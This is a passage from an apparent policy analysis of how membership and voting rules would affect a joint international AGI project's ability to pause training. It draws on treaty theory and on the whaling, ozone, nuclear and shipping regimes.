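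| Scher and colleagues | Run waits for American and Chinese approval; once it starts, either can veto a pause | Cap stays after any emergency change lapses; any council member can block a new cap | Limits fall mainly on training | One more veto over pauses and over changes to the cap |
| Aarne and Petrie | Chips lock unless enough approvers extend the rules | Old rules stay if enough approvers extend them; any approver can block new ones | Depends on the rules the approvers write | Restrictions can become looser; locking the chips gets harder unless every approver must sign an extension |
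| Hastings-Woodhouse | Staff can halt a run, which then waits for a supermajority | Simple majority for reporting rules | Internal use waits for a supermajority | A permissive newcomer can overcome a small blocking minority |

A joint AGI project could combine these designs by letting staff halt a run, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, and requiring six of nine founders (Forethought's count of founders) to agree before it restarts. New members could then vote on money and access but could not end a pause. They would probably resent this, since several governments have complained about having to follow rules that others wrote.

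### Joining, leaving and renegotiating

The rules for admitting members matter as much as the voting rules. Forethought would invite China, the European Union and any other economy willing to invest and follow the rules. Excluding a willing applicant would be a major decision requiring two-thirds of the votes, so cautious founders would find it hard to keep out a state over its views on AI.

The cost of a seat would exclude many governments anyway. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on Forethought's proposed board of governors, so the 23% on sale could provide seats for at most 22 newcomers. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. If members paid for a run of that size in proportion to their shares, a seat would cost more than ten billion dollars, which the United Arab Emirates could probably afford but Belize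 could not.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest that smaller states could form a bloc that acts as a single approver, since they might see little reason to cooperate if only major powers could sign. This would add one signature instead of dozens, and its effect would depend on how the bloc made decisions. Suppose nine small states tolerate risks of 1%, 2% and so on up to 9%. If the bloc signs a new restriction only when all nine agree, it is as permissive as its most permissive member, at 9%. If it decides by majority, it behaves like its middle member, at 5%, and adding it may change nothing if some major powers already tolerate more risk than that and others less.

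Aarne and Petrie also consider giving every state votes and requiring *k* of the *n* votes to change the rules. A state could then block a change alone only if it had at least *n* − *k* + 1 votes. They expect major powers to insist on that many, because otherwise other states could outvote them, for example to slow down a type of chip that only one country used. Smaller states could then have a vote while the major powers kept a veto in practice.

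The designs also make it harder for a state to leave after losing a vote. Scher and colleagues would require a year's notice and make a departing state give up or disable its large groups of AI chips. The chips Aarne and Petrie propose would keep enforcing the agreed rules after their owner had left. A state that could make its own chips might still escape the rules gradually by producing unrestricted ones, but the other states would have time to respond.

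The founders' advantages might not last. Intelsat's founders agreed to start with temporary rules and renegotiate later, and the permanent rules that took effect in 1973 capped the American share of votes at 40%, according to Forethought. Forethought's AGI plan would also begin with temporary rules. If its permanent rules cut the American share to 40%, the United States could still block major decisions but could no longer pause a run alone. For the first time, the other members could order a pause against American wishes, and the newcomers' votes could decide whether they did. But the permanent rules are due by 2045 or five years after the project develops AGI, whichever comes first, so they might come too late to affect the runs that produce AGI.

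## Whether more members mean weaker commitments: models and statistical tests

The founders of a joint AGI project may weaken its rules before anyone votes, to get a state to sign. Political scientists describe this as a trade-off between breadth (how many states an agreement covers) and depth (how much it makes them change their conduct). Most research on the trade-off concerns pollution and trade, where governments have signed enough treaties to compare.

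### Why large agreements might achieve little

Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) starts from the fact that no third party can make governments keep a treaty, so a state joins only if it does better inside than outside, and leaves when that stops being true. In one of his two models, the number of members, their promises and outsiders' behaviour all depend on each other. In the other, states deal with each other repeatedly and can punish cheats, but only in ways they would still want to carry out when the time came. In both models, a treaty does little better than no treaty when many countries share a resource.

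A simple example shows why. Suppose ten countries share the same air. Each unit of pollution that anyone cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2. A country acting alone cuts one unit. Treaty members count each other's benefits too, so *k* members cut *k* units each. A member that leaves saves (*k*² − 1)/2 in costs, but total cuts fall by 2*k* − 2 units because the others also do less. It stays only if

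2*k* − 2 ≥ (*k*² − 1)/2

which holds for up to three members. A fourth member would save 7.5 by leaving and lose only 6. The treaty of three raises total cuts from 10 units to 16, when all ten countries cooperating would cut 100. With a hundred countries, the treaty would still have three members and would raise the total from 100 to 106.

Slowing frontier AI creates the same temptation, because a country that keeps training still benefits from other countries' caution. But most countries have no frontier training to give up, so they lose little by signing and gain little by staying out. If only two or three countries could build a dangerous model, the result in the example is much better, because a treaty among all of them would hold.

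### Admitting willing states first

Because of this trade-off, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, thought large agreements that began small would tend to become deeper than those that began with many members. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their reasoning with eleven states that share a body of water. State 1 wants the least pollution and state 11 the most, and the same limit applies to every member. If all eleven join and decide by majority vote, they choose the limit state 6 wants, but if only states 1 to 5 join, they choose the stricter limit state 3 wants.

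Admitting the other states gradually can protect the stricter limit. Suppose state 1 wants a limit of 1, state 2 a limit of 2, and so on up to state 11. States 1 to 5, the cleanest, have set the limit at 3, and changing it takes two-thirds of the members, the majority Downs and colleagues assumed. The other states then join in order. When state 8 joins, five of the eight members want a looser limit, short of two-thirds. When state 9 joins, six of the nine do, exactly two-thirds. But they need state 4's vote, and state 4 would rather keep 3 than accept anything above 5. All eleven states can join without the limit passing 5.

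Founders of a joint AGI project could use the same method, starting with cautious governments and later admitting states that put development first. The method works because the old limit stays in force when a vote to change it fails. This helps less with a compute cap, because the same amount of compute can train more capable models as training methods improve.

Starting small also leaves the least willing states unconstrained for longer. With pollution, this means some extra water pollution, but with AI, a state left outside might train a dangerous model.

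### When members can promise different things

Gilligan argued that the trade-off comes from assuming that every member must follow an identical policy. Real treaties often don't require this. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, set different emission levels for different countries.

In his own model, each state wants to pollute at its preferred level and wants everyone else to pollute as little as possible. One state proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each member. The proposer offers the others just enough to make them sign and comply. If any invited state refuses, bargaining starts again. Members punish cheating by temporarily returning to their old pollution levels.

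Gilligan's example has five states. Without a treaty, four would each emit 1 unit and the fifth would emit 2. The table compares a treaty among all five with one that excludes the fifth state.

| Pollution from | No treaty | Treaty of all five | Treaty without the fifth state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 1 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of the three other cleaner states | 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Fifth state | 2 | 1.34 | 2 |
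| Total | 6 | 2.18 | 3.47 |

Including the reluctant fifth state makes the others cut more. Even its modest reduction benefits them, so the proposer can ask them for larger cuts in return. The cleaner states have no reason to pollute more to please the fifth state, since it cares about its own limit and would prefer theirs to be low.

The model's weak point is its explanation of why the fifth state signs, since that state would be better off if the other four had a treaty without it. In the model, no treaty can begin until every invited state agrees, so refusing only prolongs the talks. Gilligan acknowledged this limitation. Real treaties usually come into force once enough states have ratified them, so a reluctant state can stay out.

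Letting members make different promises works better for an agreement to restrict AI than for a project to build it. A restricting agreement could give India a higher compute cap than Belize, or let poorer members phase in inspections. A building project has one training run and one standard of proof for continuing it, which makes it more like the euro, where a single money supply serves every member. Gilligan thought the trade-off did apply to the euro, and suggested that the strict budget and inflation tests for joining may have been a way to keep out states that would have loosened monetary policy.

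Even a restricting agreement can't set different limits for different countries as freely as a pollution treaty can. Pollution adds up, so a generous limit for one country matters less when the others cut more. The danger from AI may depend mainly on the single riskiest training run, and if the United States stopped entirely while another member kept the right to train a superintelligence, stopping would achieve very little. A looser cap is harmless only if the state that receives it is unable or forbidden to train anything dangerous under it.

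### What treaty ratifications show

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested whether fewer states ratify demanding treaties. They recorded whether each of 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to every country had certain features, and counted how many states had ratified it by 2006. Their regression controlled for how long each treaty had been open and for its subject. The table shows how each feature changed the expected number of ratifications, other things equal.

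| Treaty feature | Change in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| A way to settle disputes | +29% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |
| Aid for all members | +79% | Yes |
| Aid for developing countries | +648% | Yes |

States were warier of numerical targets than of inspectors. This is encouraging for a joint AGI project, whose safety rules would be hard to trust without monitoring. It also suggests that a compute cap in FLOP, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, would deter some states from signing.

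Aid had by far the largest effect. Treaties that offered it to developing countries had about seven and a half times as many ratifications as similar treaties without it. The Montreal Protocol combined targets, monitoring and enforcement with aid, and 164 states had ratified it by 2006. This fits statements by several governments that they want computing power, training and access to AI models. The size of the effect is doubtful, though, because negotiators are most likely to include aid in treaties that need poor countries to join, and those treaties would attract more poor countries anyway.

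Bernauer and colleagues also tested whether treaties that decide by unanimity attract more members, as one would expect if governments value a veto, and found no significant effect. Founders might therefore be able to enlarge a project without granting vetoes, at least among states with modest stakes. The finding is weak evidence about the United States or China, which have far more to lose from being outvoted on AGI than on wildlife.

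The study measures ratification, which is weak evidence of depth because a state can ratify a treaty and then ignore it. Bernauer and colleagues could not rule out that most monitoring and enforcement clauses were little more than nominal, in which case states had no reason to fear them. A project whose inspectors had the power to stop a training run might deter governments that willingly accept reporting duties on migratory birds.

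Selection is a harder problem because the data include only treaties that governments managed to conclude. Proposals that failed because they were too demanding are missing, and negotiators may have weakened other proposals in advance to attract more members. Bernauer and colleagues say this probably made them underestimate how much specific obligations deter states, and that a trade-off may exist while governments are still bargaining. The draft AGI agreements are at that stage.

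Studies of trade agreements suggest that timing matters. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off appears when a large group writes its first agreement, because its members want very different things. They expect it to be absent in follow-up agreements. If the same holds for AI, admitting development-first states after the safety rules exist should weaken the rules less than writing them together would. But several of these governments have objected to following rules that others wrote, so they may be less willing to join after the rules are set.

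*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the world trade system, separates what members promise from how they behave. It measures depth by how much joint membership increases trade between countries. The equivalent for AI would be whether members train fewer dangerous models than they would have without an agreement, which nobody could measure until the agreement had existed for some time.

An agreement's lifespan matters too. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models a coalition whose members cooperate only in part, and finds a trade-off between narrow, deep, long-lived agreements and broad, shallow, short-lived ones. It also finds that a coalition can start small and grow large. A short-lived agreement might be enough for a pause of several months, but not for a ban meant to last until researchers know how to control superintelligence.

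### Whether enlargement slowed the European Union

Slow decisions can weaken an agreement even when its rules stay strict. The European Union is a useful test because it kept making binding laws as it admitted new members.

Hertz and Leuffen (2011), in *Too big to run?*, argue that each enlargement makes decisions harder to organise and so slows law-making. They tested this with Cox regressions, which estimated how likely a pending law was to pass at each moment and allowed the number of members to change while the law was pending. They found that law-making slowed as the membership grew.

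Dimiter Toshkov (2017), in *The impact of the Eastern enlargement on the decision-making capacity of the European Union*, found little sign of the gridlock that many had expected after twelve countries, ten of them formerly communist, joined the EU in 2004 and 2007.

These findings are compatible, since a legislature can take longer over each law without becoming deadlocked. Neither study can show what would have happened without enlargement. The EU extended majority voting over the same decades, partly to cope with growth. Candidate countries also had to adopt existing EU law before they joined, so the governments that entered had already accepted most of the rules. The speed of lawmaking also doesn't measure how strict the laws are, and the data omit proposals that officials never made because they expected opposition.

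A modest delay would matter more in an AGI project than in EU lawmaking. While EU governments argue, the old law usually stays in force, and a few more months rarely do much harm. But if a training run continues until members vote to stop it, it might finish in those few months.

The Centre for European Reform's *Does EU enlargement require voting reform?* warns that enlarging the EU to 35 or more members could disrupt foreign policy and taxation, where each government has a veto. A treaty clause allows such subjects to be moved to majority voting, but only if every government consents. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), the European Commission has acknowledged that there is still no consensus on how to govern a Union of more than 30 members. The founders of a joint AGI project would have the same problem if they admitted members with vetoes and planned to change the voting rule later.

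### When one state can go ahead alone

Excluding a development-first state keeps it from voting against a pause but does not make it pause. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models groups in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates, with some error, whether the action would do more good than harm. If each member acts on its own estimate, the action happens whenever the most optimistic member thinks it worthwhile. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone will overestimate the value of a harmful action enough to take it, even if everyone means well.

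Suppose a training run would do net harm, and each capable state independently has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If each state acts on its own judgement, the chance that the run happens is 16% with one state, 58% with five and 82% with ten. If five states instead decided by majority and obeyed the result, the chance would be 3%. Bostrom and colleagues recommend something similar, a "principle of conformity" under which people in this position give weight to what the rest of the group thinks, or follow a procedure such as a vote, instead of acting on their own judgement.

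This is a strong reason to admit an optimistic state that could act alone, because it would usually be outvoted as one of five members but would need nobody's permission as an outsider. But the argument assumes that states disagree because they make honest mistakes about the danger. A government may expect the same danger as everyone else and accept it because it would collect most of the profits, in which case other members' estimates would not change its mind. The figures also overstate the danger where governments rely on the same test results, because they would tend to make the same errors.

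*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models the profit motive in a race between several teams to build powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of care, *s*, between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the teams' enmity towards each other.

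Suppose all teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a margin Δ. The second team can win only by taking more than Δ less care than the leader. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore be careful without being overtaken only up to

*s* = Δ / *e*

or *s* = 1 if Δ is larger than *e*. A small lead or strong enmity forces it to cut corners.

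If skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster under full enmity (*e* = 1) is 67% with two teams, 80% with four and 83% with five. Halving the enmity among five teams lowers the chance to 67%, about as much as removing three of them. These figures rest on very simple assumptions and are useless as forecasts, but they suggest that bringing one more state into a project helps a little by removing a racer, while giving all the states a real share in whatever the winner builds can help much more by lowering the enmity.

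Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take greater risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. An agreement that revealed every state's progress without restricting anyone could therefore make a race more dangerous. Inviting development-first states as observers has this drawback if those states have their own frontier laboratories.

### A coalition that controls the chips

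The race can also have fewer competitors because countries outside an agreement lack the equipment. In a later defence of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a halt to superintelligence development could work without every country. It says the coalition would need the United States and China, which lead in AI, and countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands that control essential parts of the chip supply chain.

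Very few companies make the essential chips, memory and chipmaking machines. Nvidia and other American companies design most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that etch the finest circuits, and two Korean companies and one American company dominate the necessary memory. If China, the United States and their close allies stopped selling, MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. An outsider's stock would also shrink as its existing chips wore out. Members would put their own chips in monitored data centres, partly to stop outsiders from renting them remotely.

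MIRI accepts that a pause without global coverage cannot remove the risk entirely. Researchers could move to a country outside the agreement, so MIRI's proposed agreement would forbid members' citizens from assisting banned research anywhere. Companies outside the agreement could undercut those that have to pay for safety, and members would have to pay to monitor every country that stayed out.

Outsiders could also find ways to train with fewer chips. If the computation needed kept falling threefold a year, a country with a thousandth of the necessary computing power would catch up in a little over six years, as long as its chips lasted. MIRI also expects a country with little computing power to need many years to catch up, so MIRI's coalition would delay outsiders.

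MIRI would offer outsiders the use of the coalition's computers for beneficial work, and help poorer members with costs. States that refused to join would face bans on their AI services, sanctions and, if they moved towards superintelligence, sabotage or seizure of their hardware. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, also argues that a treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance, but warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. Sabotage would raise the same doubts more strongly, particularly if the target was a development-first state that had been refused a vote. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world deals with such states, but North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons.

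### When admitting a state is safer than excluding it

A state's chips and skills therefore matter more than its optimism. If a development-first state that can train frontier models stays out, it can ignore a pause and may force the members to choose between racing and coercing it. If it joins, inspectors can see its data centres even when it votes against every safety proposal. Admitting it is usually safer if it accepts inspection and cannot easily leave with its chips.

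How much a new member weakens the commitment depends on the voting rule. In the earlier example of nine founders, one tolerant newcomer could defeat a vote to stop the run, but could not restart the run when restarting required a vote. If the run waits by default until members vote to continue, founders can therefore admit a capable but optimistic state without losing their power to halt the joint run. That state would find this rule less attractive and might demand a veto over halts before joining.

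Excluding a state with no frontier chips would do little immediate harm to safety, because it could not continue the run alone. A voting seat gives it influence over other countries' work without bringing any dangerous work under control. Founders could instead offer it access and aid, which Bernauer and colleagues' results suggest would attract it. There may still be good reasons to give it a vote, such as fairness to people who would suffer from an accident, but they differ from the reasons for admitting a capable state.

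Many countries fall between these cases. India's 9.3 million allocated processor hours, for example, equal about 1,060 chips running for a year. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, roughly the peak rate of an Nvidia H100, they would total about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is thirty times the threshold for Scher and colleagues' ban and a thirtieth of the limit Forethought would set for outsiders. A coalition would therefore need India to accept its rules if it enforced the stricter ban, but could leave India outside for now under the looser limit.

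A country's position can change quickly if it buys more chips. If founders wait to admit a country until it can build frontier models, they will have to bargain with it when it has the most to give up. If they admit it earlier, they may be able to offer it access in exchange for its consent to inspections and limits on its chips.

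## How wide membership affected restraint in bodies that vote by majority

Governments have used majority voting in bodies with many members to decide on whaling, ozone protection, nuclear technology and ships' emissions. Each time, some members wanted to restrict something that others profited from or hoped to develop. Developing states rarely voted together, and offers and threats from richer governments often affected their votes.

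### Whaling: both sides recruited members

Fifteen states signed the 1946 convention that created the International Whaling Commission (IWC). According to the reference-book entry *International Whaling Commission* (2014), only whaling nations took part at first, and this "whalers club" depleted all the large whales. In the 1960s, the IWC sometimes set quotas higher than its members' fleets could fill. The small membership did not lead to restraint, because all the members wanted to hunt.

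Each member of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) has one vote, and changing the hunting rules takes three-quarters of the votes cast. In 1972 a UN conference called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling, but proposals for one failed in the IWC that year and in the next two. According to Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission*, many countries that had never hunted whales joined from 1979 out of concern for them. In 1982 the IWC adopted an indefinite moratorium by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions.

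The moratorium passed because of the new members. Five of its seven opponents (Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union) had belonged before 1979, when the IWC had fewer than twenty members, and five votes against are enough to defeat a three-quarters motion in a body of that size. Developing countries were on both sides. Seychelles, which joined in 1979, led the push for the moratorium, while Brazil and Peru voted against it.

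The newcomers had no whaling industry to give up, though, and the industry they voted to close was already in decline. EBSCO, a reference publisher, says whaling's falling profitability largely explains the moratorium. The convention also lets a member exempt itself from a new rule by objecting to it. Norway objected and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan withdrew its objection only after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters, and it kept killing whales under scientific research permits.

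Japan then recruited members of its own. Discover Wildlife's *International Whaling Commission* says Japan gave hundreds of millions of pounds in aid in return for votes, and that some of the recruits had no coastline. A Japanese fisheries official said in 2001 that aid was a major tool for winning support, but his government denied buying votes. Claims of vote buying are usually hard to test because the questions put to the vote and the alliances among donors keep changing. Dippel (2015) points out in *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations* that the IWC is unusual because the same two blocs of donors have opposed each other over one issue for three decades.

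By 2006 Japan's side had a bare majority, and it passed a declaration, by 33 votes to 32 with one abstention, that the moratorium was no longer necessary. Lifting the moratorium required a three-quarters majority, or 49 of those 65 votes, so it stayed in place. The same rule had prevented a moratorium in the 1970s. In 2018 members defeated a Japanese proposal to resume commercial whaling by 41 votes to 27. That December Japan announced it was leaving the IWC, and it has since hunted commercially in its own waters.

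Wide membership therefore helped restraint only because cautious states joined first and the default then changed. A joint AGI project could start with a protective default by requiring a vote before training, without having to recruit anyone first.

The IWC took ten years to adopt a moratorium after the UN conference called for one, and another four to bring it into force. An AGI project would have far less time. Whales live in shared seas, so one country's catch leaves fewer for every other country, but most populations could recover while Norway and Japan caught a few hundred or so a year. A single state that left an AGI project and trained a dangerous model could do much more damage than those catches did. It would also have more reason to leave, since the expected profits from AGI are far larger than those from whale meat.

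### Ozone: the members who waited were paid

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It had about thirty parties when it took effect in 1989, and every member of the United Nations has since joined.

The parties can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers through an "adjustment", which binds all parties, including those who voted against it. They must first seek consensus. If they fail, an adjustment needs two-thirds of the parties voting, including majorities of both the developing parties and the others. The parties agreed on this double majority in 1990. The 1987 text had required two-thirds of the parties, representing at least half of the group's consumption, which favoured the rich countries that used most of the chemicals.

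About 150 of today's parties are developing countries and about 50 are not. If all of them voted, the developing countries could reach two-thirds without any rich country's support, but the double majority would let around 25 rich countries block the adjustment. It also stops rich countries from imposing a limit that most developing countries oppose.

The parties have never used this power, because they have made every adjustment by consensus. The double majority may still have encouraged agreement, since each side knew it could not outvote the other. But no one has tested the rule in a real dispute, so founders who copied it for an AGI project would not know how it would work in one.

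The effect of money and extra time is much clearer. The 1987 Montreal Protocol let developing countries that used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals delay their cuts by ten years. China and India still stayed out, arguing that richer countries had caused the damage and should pay for the substitutes. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund's executive committee, which has seven members from developing countries and seven from the others, has since approved roughly $4 billion of projects.

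The 1990 text also said that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations would depend on whether the money and technology arrived. A country that did not get enough help could tell the other parties, who then had to decide what to do before anyone could treat it as a violator. This partly solved the problem of trusting a promise to share benefits later. The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade in the chemicals with them, so payments alone probably do not explain why everyone joined.

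The Montreal Protocol's limits became stricter as its membership grew. The 1987 text required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs. In 1990 the parties agreed that rich countries would stop using them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. In 2007 both groups agreed to give up the main CFC substitutes sooner, with developing countries bringing their deadline forward from 2040 to 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing old equipment. Under the models of breadth and depth, this would be surprising in a body with nearly every country in it, unless payments and separate deadlines were part of the deal.

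The Kigali Amendment of 2016 again used separate deadlines. It covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. Micronesia and Mauritius, two small island states, proposed controlling HFCs through the treaty in 2009, but India, China and others resisted for several years. The final deal split developing countries into two groups.

| Parties | First step | Final cut from their baseline |
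|---|---|---|
| Most rich countries | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China, Brazil and African states | Freeze in 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | Freeze in 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

The other states did not have to wait for the most reluctant ones, which got four more years before their freeze. But use could keep growing in the reluctant states during that time.

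A joint AGI project could copy the Montreal Protocol's payments to developing countries more easily than the extra time it gave them to comply. Ozone loss builds up over decades from every country's emissions, so a late start by India does some harm but does not undo Europe's cuts. But a ten-year exemption for one capable state could make an AI pause fail.

Giving up CFCs was also relatively cheap, because chemical companies could sell substitutes and people kept their refrigerators. Governments have no substitute for what they hope to get from AGI, so a fund to compensate them for a long pause might have to be much larger. Checking compliance would also be harder, because air measurements can reveal CFC emissions but not a training run. In 2018 scientists measuring the air found that emissions of one banned CFC had risen. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where emissions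 then fell.

### Nuclear technology: one agency to promote and police it

Under its Statute, the IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology and checks that they do not use its help for weapons. A joint AGI project that shared models and restricted them would combine similar aims, and its members would probably disagree about which should take priority.

Governments weakened the proposed controls on plutonium after more states joined the negotiations over the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Eight Western and allied states started the drafting, and in 1956 the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined them. The draft would have let the agency control the plutonium that assisted reactors produced. Homi Bhabha, who led India's nuclear programme, objected that this would permanently divide the world into states that had atomic power and states that the agency supervised.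 The compromise let a country keep the plutonium it needed for peaceful work, under continuing inspection, and let the agency demand only the excess. A conference of 81 states then adopted the Statute unanimously.

Bhabha also pointed out that a country could accept inspection of projects the agency helped and use what it learned in a separate programme that nobody inspected. India's 1974 nuclear test showed how little the early controls covered. The device used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied on a promise of peaceful use, without IAEA inspections.

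Wider participation did weaken the draft, and India gave development as its reason. The Soviet Union also disliked intrusive inspection. The states that already had nuclear weapons did not offer to put their own military programmes under the agency, so Bhabha's complaint about unequal rules was accurate, whatever else he wanted. The agency got much broader inspection rights only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and required members without nuclear weapons to accept checks on all their nuclear material.

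The IAEA began with more than fifty members and now has about 180, but most of them have no vote on whether a country has broken its inspection agreement. A 35-member Board of Governors makes that decision, and it decides most questions by a simple majority of votes cast. Some board seats go to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and others rotate among regions.

Iran had hidden enrichment work from inspectors for years. In September 2005 the Board voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, to find it in breach. Argentina, Ecuador, Ghana, India and Peru voted in favour. Venezuela voted against, and the abstainers included Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Africa, Russia and China. If the five developing countries in favour and all the abstainers had voted with Venezuela, the resolution would have lost by 18 votes to 17.

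In February 2006 the Board voted by 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against. Brazil now voted in favour, as did Egypt after the text mentioned the goal of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Algeria, Indonesia and South Africa were among those that abstained.

The change had more to do with the great powers than with the size of the agency. Days before the vote, Russia and China had agreed with the United States, Britain and France that the Board should report Iran. The United States was also negotiating a civil nuclear deal with India, and the American ambassador in Delhi said publicly that the deal would fail in Congress if India did not vote against Iran. The Indian government denied that the deal and its vote were connected. Either way, India voted in favour both times, half a century after it led the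 resistance to inspections, so a government's early hostility to a safety rule is a poor predictor of how it will vote on another country's violation.

The vote did not stop Iran, which ended its voluntary cooperation with wider inspections and resumed enriching uranium that month. The Security Council imposed sanctions in December, more than four years after an opposition group had exposed the secret sites. Governments trying to restrain an AGI project would rarely have four years, because a training run lasts months. Enrichment also needs large plants and a material that inspectors can weigh, whereas a finished model can be copied.

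Board members gave up less in the Iran votes than they would by voting for an AGI pause. Most were restricting one other country, although some abstainers worried about a precedent that might limit their own right to enrich. A general pause in training would restrict every member that was paying for the run. Part of the concern about AGI is that it could kill people across borders without anyone deciding that it should, whereas someone has to decide to use nuclear weapons.

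### Shipping: a majority for delay

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has 176 member states (PortNews, *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027*, 2026). Its members spent years negotiating the net-zero framework, which would limit emissions from ships' fuel and charge owners who exceed the limits. The framework would become part of Annex VI to MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships.

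Only the parties to Annex VI can adopt such an amendment, by a two-thirds majority. There were 108 of them in April 2025, with 97% of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee, 83rd session (MEPC 83), 7-11 April 2025* (2025). After adoption, governments that don't object count as having accepted the amendment. Under a resolution in IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its eighty-third session*, for example, another amendment is treated as accepted unless a third of the parties, or parties with half of the world's tonnage, object by a set date. Opponents of a rule therefore do best to stop it before adoption.

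Developing countries disagreed about the framework from the beginning. Gabbatiss (2025), in *Q&A*, describes how 47 countries, mostly Pacific, Caribbean, European and African, proposed a levy on every tonne of emissions. Brazil, China, Saudi Arabia and South Africa preferred tradable credits, and argued that a universal levy would damage developing countries' exports and raise food prices. Support for the levy grew to more than 60 countries. One analysis found that its backers probably had the votes to win, but everyone wanted broader agreement, so they accepted a compromise based on credits.

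The compromise was much weaker than the Pacific islands wanted. For 2028 they had proposed a basic target of cutting emissions to 16% below those of normal fuel and a higher target of 100%, which would have put a price on all emissions. Groups led by Saudi Arabia and Argentina proposed 1.9% and 3.2%. The final figures were 4% and 17%. Researchers at University College London estimated that the measures would cut emissions to 10% below their 2008 level by 2030, half the minimum cut that members had set in 2023. The search for wide support weakened the rules, although the voting rule did not require support to be so wide.

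In April 2025 Saudi Arabia called a vote, and the compromise passed by 63 to 16, with 25 abstentions. The American delegation had already walked out. RNZ (2025) reported that the Pacific islands abstained because they thought the compromise would do too little, too late. Members planned to adopt the compromise formally in October.

By then the United States was working to defeat it. In *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*, Friedman, Bearak and Smialek cite nine anonymous American, European and developing-country diplomats who described threats of tariffs, sanctions and cancelled visas, aimed mostly at small or poor countries that depend on the American economy. American officials told an Asian ambassador that his country's sailors could no longer go ashore at American ports if he voted for the plan. The US government denied intimidating or personally threatening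 anyone, but it had publicly promised to penalize supporters. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said he had spoken to officials in about 20 countries.

On the last day, Brazil asked for a vote on adoption, and Saudi Arabia then asked for a vote to adjourn for a year. Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* explains that the IMO's lawyers said procedural motions are voted on first. The adjournment needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight delegations absent. It would have failed if four of the 57 had voted against it.

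| Country | April 2025: approve the framework | October 2025: delay adoption for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, Russia | Against | For |
| China, India | For | For |
| Brazil | For | Against |
| Greece, Cyprus | For | Abstained |

Kenya, Colombia, Liberia, Panama and the Bahamas also voted for delay. Chile, Mexico and most of the Pacific states that took part opposed it. The opponents included some of the poorest and most exposed members, so the label "developing" would have been nearly useless for predicting the result.

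*Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework*, from the engine industry association CIMAC, counts 127 delegations in October, up from 103 in April. If Annex VI still had about 108 parties, at least 19 of the October delegations came from countries that could not have voted on adoption, which is more than the eight-vote margin. The totals do not show how these delegations voted or whether they abstained, so wider participation may have decided the result or made no difference. Founders of an AGI project could avoid the problem by giving procedural votes only to members that may vote on the decision itself.

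Pressure probably mattered more than the extra delegations, since many governments changed sides. Researchers at UCL at first took these changes as evidence that the American threats had worked, according to India Shipping News' *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed*. Their later account in the same outlet, *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*, was more cautious, calling American and Saudi pressure central but the full explanation hard to separate out. For example, threats against small states do not easily explain why China voted for delay. Some governments may have welcomed the vote to adjourn because it let them avoid punishment without rejecting the framework.

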